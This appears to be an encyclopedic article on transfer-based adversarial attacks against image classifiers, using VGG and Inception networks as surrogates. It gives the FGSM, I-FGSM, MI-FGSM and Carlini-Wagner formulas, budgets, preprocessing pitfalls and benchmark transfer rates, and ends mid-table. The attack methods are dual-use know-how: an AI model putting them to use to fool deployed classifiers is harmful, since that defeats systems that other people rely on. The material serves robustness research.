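# VGG and Inception networks as surrogate models for adversarial examples

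## Surrogate models and transferred adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that assigns labels to images, mislabels it. The usual ways of computing one require full access to the classifier. An attacker without that access can compute the example on a surrogate model, a different network whose weights are public, and then submit it to the classifier under attack, the target model. The target often mislabels the image too, which researchers call transfer. Much of the research on transfer has used surrogates from VGG and Inception, two families of image-recognition networks that first appeared in 2014.

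### Classifiers, loss and gradients

An image enters a classifier as a long list of numbers, which the formulas below call $x$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, gives 150,528 of them. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers with learned weights and ends with one raw score per label. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities,

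$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

where $i$ is the label in question and $j$ runs over all labels. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most experiments in this field, has 1,000 labels in its standard version.

Training requires a measure of error, called the loss, which is commonly the cross-entropy $J(x,y) = -\log F(x)_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives 0.1. During training, an algorithm computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker uses the same method but keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J(x,y)$. Each entry of this gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as one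 of the 150,528 numbers in the input increases.

The change must also stay small. Most work on transfer limits the largest change to any single pixel value (the $L_\infty$ distance) to a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, often 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. Other work uses the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images ($L_2$). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such distance perfectly matches human judgement of similarity.

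### Kinds of attack

A white-box attack uses the weights and gradients of the target network, while a black-box attack does not. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, divide black-box attacks by what the attacker gets back from the target. Score-based attacks use the target's output scores to search for an adversarial example, and decision-based attacks use only its labels. Both require queries to the target, sometimes a great many. A transfer attack requires no queries, because the attacker creates the adversarial example with a white-box attack on the surrogate and then applies it to the target.

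An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for them in their benchmark, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks. The formulas below are for untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label in the formula with the chosen one and changes the image to lower the loss.

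### The one-step attack, and a linear example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

Here $x'$ is the adversarial image, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget would raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, by changing pixel values by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

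A classifier with three inputs shows what happens when an adversarial example made on one network is used against another. The score is the weighted sum of the inputs, and a score above zero means the correct label. The surrogate has the weights (1, −2, 3). Its loss rises as its score falls, so the loss gradient and the weights have opposite signs. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the step is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which changes the surrogate's score by −0.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.6.

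Now apply the same step to target A, with weights (2, −1, 1). Its score changes by −0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.4. For target B, with weights (−1, 2, 1), the sum is +0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.2, so the attack pushes the score further towards the correct label. For the input (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) all three models happen to start from the same score:

| Model | Weights | Score before | Score after, ε = 0.1 | Score after, ε = 0.15 |
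|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (1, −2, 3) | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Target A | (2, −1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Target B | (−1, 2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

At the smaller budget, only the surrogate misclassifies the input, even though target A's signs all match the surrogate's. At the larger budget, target A misclassifies it too. This step does not work on target B at any budget.

If the target has weights $v_i$ and the surrogate has weights $w_i$, the perturbation computed on the surrogate changes the target's score by $-\epsilon \sum_i v_i \, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Only the signs of the surrogate's weights matter. Perturbing input $i$ lowers the target's score by $\epsilon |v_i|$ if $v_i$ and $w_i$ have the same sign, and raises it by the same amount if they have opposite signs.

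With many inputs, the signs of the surrogate's and target's weights need not agree closely for the attack to transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the weights have average size $m$ and there are $n$ inputs, the step moves the surrogate's score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ while the change to each pixel stays the same. If, for simplicity, all weights have the same size and the two models share a fraction $p$ of their signs, the target's score falls by $\epsilon m n (2p - 1)$. For a photograph with 150,528 values and only 51% agreement, this equals the effect of about 3,000 values all pushing the score down. Over a short distance, a deep network's input gradient acts like these weights, even though the network is not linear. The corresponding measure of agreement is gradient alignment, which is how closely the input gradients of surrogate and target point in the same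 direction.

### Iterated attacks and overfitting

Because the loss of a real network curves, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide some distance away. The iterated form, I-FGSM, takes $T$ small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x'_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_k,y))\}, \qquad x'_0 = x$$

The index $k$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size (usually $\epsilon/T$), and $\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. In the linear example, ten such steps would end at the same point as the single large step, since the signs never change. On a real network they end at a different point, and the attack almost always succeeds against the surrogate itself.

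The gain often does not carry over to other networks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to overfitting. Two networks trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries, but each also has its own small, irregular regions of high loss. An attack that takes the steepest direction at every step easily ends up in one of these regions, which the other network does not share. The paper compares finding an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and the target as the unseen test data.

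Their remedy is momentum, a running sum of past gradients, which gives MI-FGSM:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu \cdot g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x'_k,y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x'_k,y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x'_{k+1} = x'_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

The vector $g_k$ holds the accumulated gradient and starts at zero. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past to keep. When $\mu$ is 0, the method is I-FGSM, and when $\mu$ is 1, the value that transferred best in their tests, all earlier gradients count equally. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It puts the steps on a common scale, because raw gradients vary widely in size between steps.

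The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that each network misclassified. The attacks were untargeted with a budget of 16, and the iterated methods used ten steps. The two studies used different image sets, so comparisons are safest within a row.

| Study | Surrogate | Tested on | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inception-v3 | itself | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
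| Dong and colleagues | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | itself | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 |

In both 2017 and 2026, iteration made the attack far stronger on the surrogate but usually weaker on the targets. Dong and colleagues measured twelve transfers between ordinarily trained networks. I-FGSM did worse than FGSM in ten and slightly better in two, both with Inception-v3 as the target. The benefit of momentum over a single step also varies, from about 20 points between the two Inception networks to about 3 from ResNet-50 to VGG-16.

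Two further observations favour the overfitting account. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on the target models fell gradually, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, describe a method that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. This improves transfer but slightly reduces the attack's success on the surrogate, as one would expect if the variation kept the attack from fitting the surrogate's peculiarities. Dong and colleagues mention another possible reason for the success of momentum. Steadier steps move the image further from the original in Euclidean distance, even under the same per-pixel limit, and the larger change may itself help. MI-FGSM is still a common starting point for new attacks; *Optimizing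 the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds an adaptive step to it and to seven other momentum methods.

### The Carlini-Wagner objective

The attack by Carlini and Wagner (C&W) has no fixed budget. The attacker looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$, by minimising

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

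over images $x'$ with all values between 0 and 1. The first term is the squared Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image. The second compares the highest logit among the other labels with the logit of $t$, and it stops falling once $t$ leads by $\kappa$, the confidence parameter. The constant $c$ weighs the two terms against each other. As the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains for the version with $\kappa = 0$, the attacker searches for the value of $c$ that gives the smallest distance, and once $t$ is in the lead only the distance remains to be reduced.

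Keeping the perturbation small makes the adversarial example less likely to transfer. With $\kappa = 0$, the result generally lies close to the surrogate's decision boundary, according to *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022). A target with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly. A higher $\kappa$ places the image deeper inside the surrogate's region for the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner computed such high-confidence examples on an unprotected network and found that they transferred to a network trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to protect networks against adversarial examples.

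### The first reports of transfer

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported both adversarial examples and their transfer. Its main transfer experiments used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The researchers split the 60,000 training images into two non-overlapping halves and trained three small networks, two on one half and one on the other. Adversarial examples made for one of the two networks trained on the same half caused an error rate of 26.2% on the second, which had a different layout, and 5.9% on the network trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same size caused error rates between 2% and 3%, so the effect across training sets was real but small. When the researchers enlarged the changes by about two thirds, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still had almost no effect.

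Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples occupy extremely rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this would make transfer hard to explain, since there would be little reason for two networks to share the same pockets. They argued that adversarial examples depend on the direction of the change, and that networks trained for the same task share such directions because they learn similar weights. To test this, they computed adversarial digits on a deep network and passed them to two shallow models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network, which responds only near learned reference points. Among digits that both the deep network and the shallow model misclassified, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the radial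 basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that linear behaviour explains a significant part of transfer, though it leaves some of the shared errors unexplained.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) attacked a system that was actually hidden from the researchers, which neither earlier paper had done. They used what they called a substitute model, a surrogate that the attacker trains on the target's outputs. They began with 150 digit images and had the target, a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, label them. They trained a small network on these labels and shifted each image in the direction to which that network's output was most sensitive. They then sent the shifted images to MetaMind for labels and repeated the cycle. The resulting substitute recognised only 81% of ordinary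 digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial digits computed on the substitute. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times the limit now usual for photographs.

Later that year, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the experiments to other kinds of model, including decision trees and support vector machines. Using a logistic regression as the substitute and 800 queries to each target, they created adversarial examples that classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified at rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

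The MetaMind paper also includes an early test of whether the choice of surrogate matters. The researchers tried nine substitute architectures against a target they had trained themselves and concluded that the architecture had a limited impact. Their figures give some reason to doubt this. The share of adversarial digits that fooled the target ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, the largest drop came from removing all convolutional layers (the layers that scan an image for local patterns), and the best substitute had the same architecture as the target.

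Training a substitute model by querying the target worked for handwritten digits. Dong and colleagues considered this impractical for ImageNet because it would take an enormous number of queries. They instead computed their attacks on networks already trained on the same 1,000 labels.

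## The VGG and Inception families and how they became standard surrogates

VGG and Inception networks both competed in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a yearly image recognition contest. According to *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), Google's team won the classification task with GoogLeNet, an Inception network, and a top-5 error of 6.67%. The Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, after which VGG is named, came second with 7.32%. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five most probable labels. Both teams averaged the outputs of seven networks, but VGG had the lower error when single networks were compared. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reports 7.0% for the best VGG network, which was finished after the contest, and 7.9% for one GoogLeNet.

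### VGG-16 and VGG-19

Simonyan and Zisserman wanted to isolate the effect of depth, so they took one plain design and increased it from 11 weight layers to 19, keeping its other features fixed.

Most of these are convolutional layers, which slide a set of small filters over a grid of numbers. Each filter produces a new grid, called a channel. Every VGG filter covers a 3×3 square across all channels of its input, so a filter in the first layer, where the channels are the three colours, has 27 weights. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) after each layer replaces negative values with zero. Max pooling follows every two to four convolutional layers and keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 square, which halves the height and width of the grid.

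| Stage | Grid | Channels | Convolutional layers, VGG-16 | Convolutional layers, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224×224 | 64 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 112×112 | 128 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 56×56 | 256 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 28×28 | 512 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 14×14 | 512 | 3 | 4 |

The last pooling step leaves a 7×7 grid with 512 channels, or 25,088 numbers. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input. They have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs, and the last 1,000 are the logits. These layers hold most of VGG's weights. In VGG-16, the first one alone has 25,088 × 4,096 weights, about 103 million of the network's 138 million, while the 13 convolutional layers together have fewer than 15 million.

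Stacked layers of small filters can cover a wide area. Two consecutive 3×3 layers respond to a 5×5 patch of their input, and three respond to a 7×7 patch. With $C$ channels throughout, three such layers need $3 \times 9C^2 = 27C^2$ weights, compared with $49C^2$ for a single 7×7 layer, and they apply the ReLU three times instead of once. Simonyan and Zisserman tested the benefit of stacking by replacing each pair of 3×3 layers in a 13-layer version with one 5×5 layer, which raised the top-1 error by 7 points. Increasing the depth from 16 to 19 layers did not reduce the top-1 error further. It was 24.8% for both VGG-16 and VGG-19 when tested at several image sizes.

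### The Inception block

The Google team designed GoogLeNet around a limit on computation, about 1.5 billion multiplications and additions per image. Its basic unit, the Inception block, sends the same input through four branches side by side and stacks their output channels. The first block in GoogLeNet receives a 28×28 grid with 192 channels:

| Branch | Steps | Output channels | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
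| 1 | 1×1 convolution | 64 | 12,288 |
| 2 | 1×1 convolution to 96 channels, then 3×3 convolution | 128 | 129,024 |
| 3 | 1×1 convolution to 16 channels, then 5×5 convolution | 32 | 15,872 |
| 4 | 3×3 max pooling, then 1×1 convolution | 32 | 6,144 |

The block's output has 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels on the same grid. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each position separately. In the second and third branches, it reduces the number of channels before the larger filters. Without it, the 5×5 filters would need 192 × 32 × 25 = 153,600 weights, almost ten times as many as the third branch has now.

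GoogLeNet starts with ordinary convolutions and pooling, followed by nine Inception blocks. It then averages each channel over the final 7×7 grid, so only 1,024 numbers enter its one fully connected layer. This is the main reason it is so much smaller than VGG. During training, the team attached two small classifiers to blocks in the middle of the network to strengthen the gradient reaching the early layers. They removed both afterwards, so the classifiers play no part in an attack on the finished network.

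Szegedy and colleagues derived the Inception block from a theory about sparse networks, but they called it "still questionable" whether the theory explained the network's quality.

### From Inception-v2 to Xception

The name Inception-v2 refers to two different networks. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) use it for a new 42-layer network in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. In *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning*, Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues (2016) use it for an earlier network, GoogLeNet with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales the activations inside a network using statistics gathered during training. Published weights named Inception-v2 usually belong to the batch-normalised GoogLeNet.

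The 2015 paper's main idea was to replace large filters with sequences of smaller ones that need less computation. Two 3×3 layers replace a 5×5 layer and save 28% of the computation. A 3×1 filter followed by a 1×3 filter covers the same area as a 3×3 filter and saves 33%. The network uses 1×7 and 7×1 filters in sequence on the 17×17 grids in its middle layers, but this kind of split worked poorly in early layers. The paper also introduced label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label. The resulting network, Inception-v3, has fewer than 25 million parameters and had a top-1 error of 21.2%.

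The input grew to 299×299 pixels in the same period. *A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) dates the change to Inception-v3, although the 42-layer network in the 2015 paper already had the larger input.

Inception-v4 is mostly a tidier, larger version of Inception-v3. Google had previously split each model across several machines for training, which made the team cautious about changing layer sizes. New software removed the need to split models, so the team gave all blocks at the same grid size a uniform design and added more blocks.

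Inception-ResNet-v2 takes about as much computation to run as Inception-v4 but adds the skip connections of residual networks, which carry a layer's input directly to its output. Each block combines its branches with a 1×1 convolution and adds the result to the block's input. In versions with more than 1,000 filters, the last layers sometimes began to produce only zeros during training. Szegedy and colleagues prevented this by multiplying each block's result by a factor between 0.1 and 0.3 before the addition. The skip connections made training much faster but barely changed the accuracy, with a top-1 error of 19.9% compared with 20.0% for Inception-v4.

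Xception, which François Chollet introduced in 2016, takes the separation of tasks further. An ordinary 3×3 filter combines values across space and across all channels at once. Xception applies a separate 3×3 filter to each channel and mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution. For a layer with 256 input and 256 output channels, this cuts the number of weights from 589,824 to 67,840. Xception also has skip connections.

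In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested 18 ImageNet networks. The figures below come from that paper, except for the input sizes and the Xception row. The Xception figures are Chollet's.

| Network | Year | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Input | Top-1 / top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 138 | 224×224 | 71.5 / 89.8 |
| VGG-19 | 2014 | 19 | 144 | 224×224 | 71.1 / 89.8 |
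| GoogLeNet (Inception-v1) | 2014 | 22 | 6.7 | 224×224 | 69.8 / 89.6 |
| Inception-v2 (batch-normalised) | 2015 | 48 | 11.3 | 224×224 | 73.9 / 91.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 2015 | 48 | 23.9 | 299×299 | 78.0 / 93.9 |
| Inception-v4 | 2016 | 76 | 42.9 | 299×299 | 80.2 / 95.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 2016 | 96 | 56.1 | 299×299 | 80.4 / 95.3 |
| Xception | 2016 | 36 | 22.9 | 299×299 | 79.0 / 94.5 |

Layer counts for branched networks depend on the counting rule, and parameter counts vary by source. The 2015 paper gives 5 million parameters for GoogLeNet, while the layer sizes in the original paper add up to about 7 million. The accuracies are for particular sets of published weights, which is why VGG-16 does worse here than in its creators' own tests.

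### The input gradient in each family

VGG is a single chain of layers. Let $h_0 = x$ be the input image and $h_l = f_l(h_{l-1})$ the output of layer $l$, and let $A_l$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of that layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. With $L$ layers up to the logits, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x J = A_1^\top A_2^\top \cdots A_L^\top \,(F(x) - e_y)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits, which equals the predicted probabilities minus $e_y$, a vector with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The computation runs from right to left, from the logits back to the pixels. A ReLU passes the gradient on where its input was positive and sets it to zero everywhere else. Max pooling passes the gradient to the largest of the four values, and the other three get zero.

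An Inception block has four functions $b_1, \dots, b_4$ of the same input $h$, and the gradient that arrives from above splits into four parts $g_1, \dots, g_4$, one for each branch's channels. If $B_k$ is the derivative matrix of branch $k$, the gradient at the block's input is the sum

$$\nabla_h J = \sum_{k=1}^{4} B_k^\top g_k$$

For example, in a chain of three layers with scalar slopes 2, −1 and 0.5, an incoming gradient of 1 becomes 2 × (−1) × 0.5 = −1. If any slope were zero, the resulting gradient would be zero. In a block with four branches whose slopes are 2, −1, 0.5 and 0, incoming gradients of 1, 3, 2 and 5 give 2 − 3 + 1 + 0 = 0. The zero slope removes only its own branch's term, and the total is zero here because the other three terms happen to cancel.

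Each of GoogLeNet's nine blocks has four branches, so there are $4^9 = 262{,}144$ ways to choose one branch per block, and the gradient sums the contributions of all of them. VGG's gradient also sums over many routes, through different channels and positions. GoogLeNet's routes vary in number of layers and filter size, whereas VGG's are all the same in both respects.

Each block in Inception-ResNet-v2 computes $h + sR(h)$, where $R$ is the branches and $s$ is the scaling factor, and then applies a ReLU. If $g$ is the gradient just before that ReLU and $B_R$ is the derivative matrix of $R$, the block passes back $g + sB_R^\top g$. The first term bypasses the block's filters.

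### Preprocessing and the perturbation budget

Software shifts or rescales pixel values from their original range of 0 to 255 before passing them to a published network, just as the network's creators did during training. The conventions differ between networks. An attacker who sets the perturbation budget after this step has to convert it. In the table, $v$ is the original pixel value.

| Convention | Calculation | Resulting range | 16 pixel levels become |
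|---|---|---|---|
| VGG in Caffe and Keras | $v$ minus the channel's mean | about −124 to 151 | 16 |
| Plain 0 to 1 scale | $v/255$ | 0 to 1 | 0.063 |
| Inception in TF-Slim and Keras | $v/127.5 - 1$ | −1 to 1 | 0.125 |
| torchvision | ($v/255$ minus mean) / standard deviation | about −2.1 to 2.6 | 0.27 to 0.28 |

The software libraries Caffe, TF-Slim, Keras and torchvision come with pretrained networks. Torchvision normalizes each colour channel with its own mean and standard deviation, so the same perturbation budget has three slightly different values after normalization. The weights for its pretrained Inception-v3 came from Google's TensorFlow software, so the network takes input in the torchvision convention and converts it internally to the range −1 to 1.

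Mixing up the two pixel scales changes the strength of the attack. An attacker who uses 0.063 on the −1 to 1 scale allows changes of only 8 pixel levels, and one who uses 0.125 on the 0 to 1 scale allows 32. The direction of a gradient-sign step stays the same, because multiplying the input by a positive constant does not change the sign of any gradient entry. In an attack that measures Euclidean distance, such as Carlini and Wagner's, the scale also changes the balance between the distance and the loss.

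In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, an early comparison of surrogates from the two families, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) misstate the Inception preprocessing step. They write that the software divides a pixel value by 255, subtracts 2 and multiplies by 2, which would give a range of −4 to −2 instead of the −1 to 1 they state. The number to subtract is 0.5. They used the default Keras models, so the error may be only in the text.

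VGG brings two further complications. Caffe stores colours in the order blue, green, red, and Keras kept this order for its VGG weights, along with the three channel means, 103.939, 116.779 and 123.68. The attacker must reverse the order before passing the image to another network. Subtracting the means also gives each channel a different permitted range, from −103.939 to 151.061 for blue and from −123.68 to 131.32 for red. The attack software that Petrov and Hospedales used accepted only one minimum and maximum for the whole image, so they let the attack run, then converted the result to ordinary pixels, clipped values to between 0 and 255, applied the perturbation limit and rounded to whole numbers. Rounding matters because common image formats store whole numbers, and it can erase a very small perturbation.

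Input size is another source of error, because resizing an adversarial image from 299×299 to 224×224 blends neighbouring pixels and so alters the perturbation. Petrov and Hospedales avoided this by using 224×224 images for both families, although this is below the usual input size for Inception networks. They recommended an older version of Keras because newer versions at the time did not accept the smaller images.

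### Published weights

Simonyan and Zisserman needed two to three weeks to train a single VGG network on a machine with four graphics processors. They built their software on Caffe and released the weights of VGG-16 and VGG-19. They also reused the networks to classify images from other collections. They removed the final layer, kept the other weights fixed, and trained a linear classifier on the 4,096 outputs of the layer before it.

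Caffe's public collection of models soon included GoogLeNet as well. Google later published weights through TF-Slim for both VGG networks and for the Inception series up to Inception-ResNet-v2, and the accuracies Su and colleagues list for these networks match Google's figures for that release. With Keras, downloading a model took one line of code. Petrov and Hospedales compared five networks, all standard Keras models: VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3, Xception and Inception-ResNet-v2. Torchvision offered the VGG networks, GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, but not Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 or Xception.

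### The NIPS 2017 competition and the customary model set

In 2017, researchers at Google Brain organised a competition on adversarial examples at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). Some teams submitted attacks, others defended classifiers, and the organisers ran them against each other. The attackers could not see the defences, so they depended on transfer. The organisers supplied a development set of 1,000 images with ImageNet labels, each 299×299 pixels, and set perturbation budgets between 4 and 16 levels.

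Inception-v3 and its successors could take the 299-pixel images unchanged, but the images had to be resized for a VGG surrogate. VGG's first fully connected layer requires the 7×7 grid that a 224-pixel image produces, and a 299-pixel image would produce a 9×9 grid.

Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks with their momentum method. In the accompanying paper they used seven networks, six of them from the Inception family. These were Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, the residual network ResNet-152, and three versions of Inception-v3 or Inception-ResNet-v2 that had undergone adversarial training, which means training partly on adversarial examples.

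Later papers on transfer adopted much of this setup. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 images of 299×299 pixels from a set it describes as "widely used in adversarial attack research", with a budget of 16 and ten steps. Its targets still include the three adversarially trained Inception networks.

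### VGG as a training model for generators

VGG also serves as a surrogate in transfer research that trains a generator instead of computing a new perturbation for each image. The generator is a neural network that takes an image and outputs an adversarial version in a single pass. It learns from gradients that pass back through a classifier, so the classifier's weights must be known. This surrogate classifier is often VGG-16.

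In *NAT* (2025), Nakka and Alahi trained 512 generators on VGG-16, one to disrupt the response of each channel in a fourth-stage layer. They first trained each generator briefly on about 3% of the images, ranked the generators by how well their outputs fooled a separate network, DenseNet-121, and then trained the best 40 in full. The top-ranked generator fooled 41 other networks at an average rate of 60.6%, compared with 44.6% for the best of four earlier generator methods. Another of the 40 reached 64.4%, but identifying it as the best requires the results on the target networks.

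With the same surrogate, the 40 averages ranged from 39.6% to 64.4% depending on the channel. Nakka and Alahi also found that nearly all of the briefly trained generators fooled VGG-16 itself, so success on the surrogate was a poor guide to transfer, as it was for the iterated attacks that overfit.

### Reasons for the habit

Convenience clearly played a part. Downloading a pretrained network saved weeks of training, and the libraries handled the architecture and preprocessing. But this explains why researchers used pretrained networks better than it explains which ones they chose, since Keras and torchvision supplied ResNet-50 just as readily. Inception had the practical advantages that its later versions took inputs the same size as the competition images, and that researchers at Google had published adversarially trained versions, which other researchers wanted as difficult targets for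 their attacks.

Researchers also have an incentive to keep the networks used in earlier papers so that readers can compare results. Niu and colleagues' choice of targets fits this incentive, but it allows only a limited comparison. In their tests, 44.2% of the MI-FGSM images computed on ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark gives 37.4% for the same attack, budget, number of steps, surrogate and target. The gap of nearly 7 points probably comes from differences in the images or network weights, and many papers claim improvements no larger than that. To compare methods reliably, researchers have to rerun the old ones alongside the new one. Niu and colleagues present their eight rival methods this way, on targets that include vision transformers, which did not exist when the oldest of these methods appeared. The old networks are no longer strictly necessary if every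 method has to be rerun anyway.

Petrov and Hospedales give a third reason. They argue that web services have an incentive to adapt free, well-known and accurate networks, so an attacker could expect the hidden target to resemble a public network. This was plausible in 2019 because Simonyan and Zisserman had already shown how to reuse VGG for other image collections, and Google's researchers promoted Inception for mobile devices and for very large volumes of data. However, Petrov and Hospedales do not count the services that ran such networks, so the likeness remains an assumption.

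A network can become the standard surrogate for these reasons even if its adversarial examples don't transfer best. Su and colleagues found in 2018 that examples from VGG transferred well to all the other networks they tested, while most examples from other networks fooled only networks in the same family. Even so, many papers in the following years used Inception-v3 as their main surrogate.

### ResNet-50 as the newer default

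ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, has since taken over much of this role. Wang and colleagues use it as the surrogate in their 2026 benchmark, and Niu and colleagues use it for all their tests of individual components and of combinations with other methods. For their main results, Niu and colleagues use ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ViT-B, a vision transformer, as surrogates. They do not use VGG as a surrogate or as one of their nine targets.

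The replacement is less complete among the targets. Five of the nine are Inception networks: Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 and the three adversarially trained ones. The choice of targets affects which surrogate appears better. The table compares ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 as surrogates on the other seven targets, using averages of the untargeted success rates that Niu and colleagues report. GGS, their own method, adds 20 gradient computations at nearby points to each step of MI-FGSM.

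| Attack | Surrogate | Four Inception targets (%) | Three other targets (%) | All seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| MI-FGSM | Inception-v3 | 38.7 | 26.6 | 33.5 |
| GGS | ResNet-50 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 78.5 |
| GGS | Inception-v3 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 64.9 |

With MI-FGSM, Inception-v3 outperforms ResNet-50 by about 7 points overall, but only because it does better on targets from its own family. ResNet-50 does slightly better on the other three targets, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers. With GGS, ResNet-50 is ahead in both groups, and its lead outside the Inception family grows to more than 27 points. Averaging over the usual target set therefore favours Inception surrogates, and the ranking also depends on the attack.

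## Measuring transfer

Published transfer rates for the same pair of networks can differ widely. For MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 55.8%, while Wang and colleagues found 37.4% and Niu and colleagues 44.2% at the same budget. This 18-point spread is more than twice Inception-v3's lead over ResNet-50 as an MI-FGSM surrogate in Niu and colleagues' results. A ranking of surrogates therefore means little without knowing how the researchers measured transfer.

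### Two ways to count

Let $s$ be the surrogate, $f$ the target, $x'_n$ the adversarial image computed from the $n$-th original, $y_n$ its correct label and $N$ the number of images. The notation $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The full count divides the images that fool the target by all adversarial images:

$$R_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_n) \neq y_n]$$

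The narrow count considers only the images that fooled the surrogate:

$$R_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{\sum_n \mathbf{1}[s(x'_n) \neq y_n \text{ and } f(x'_n) \neq y_n]}{\sum_n \mathbf{1}[s(x'_n) \neq y_n]}$$

The two counts can rank surrogates differently, as in this invented example with 1,000 images:

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fool the surrogate | 600 | 1,000 |
| Of these, images that also fool the target | 300 | 400 |
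| Images that do not fool the surrogate | 400 | 0 |
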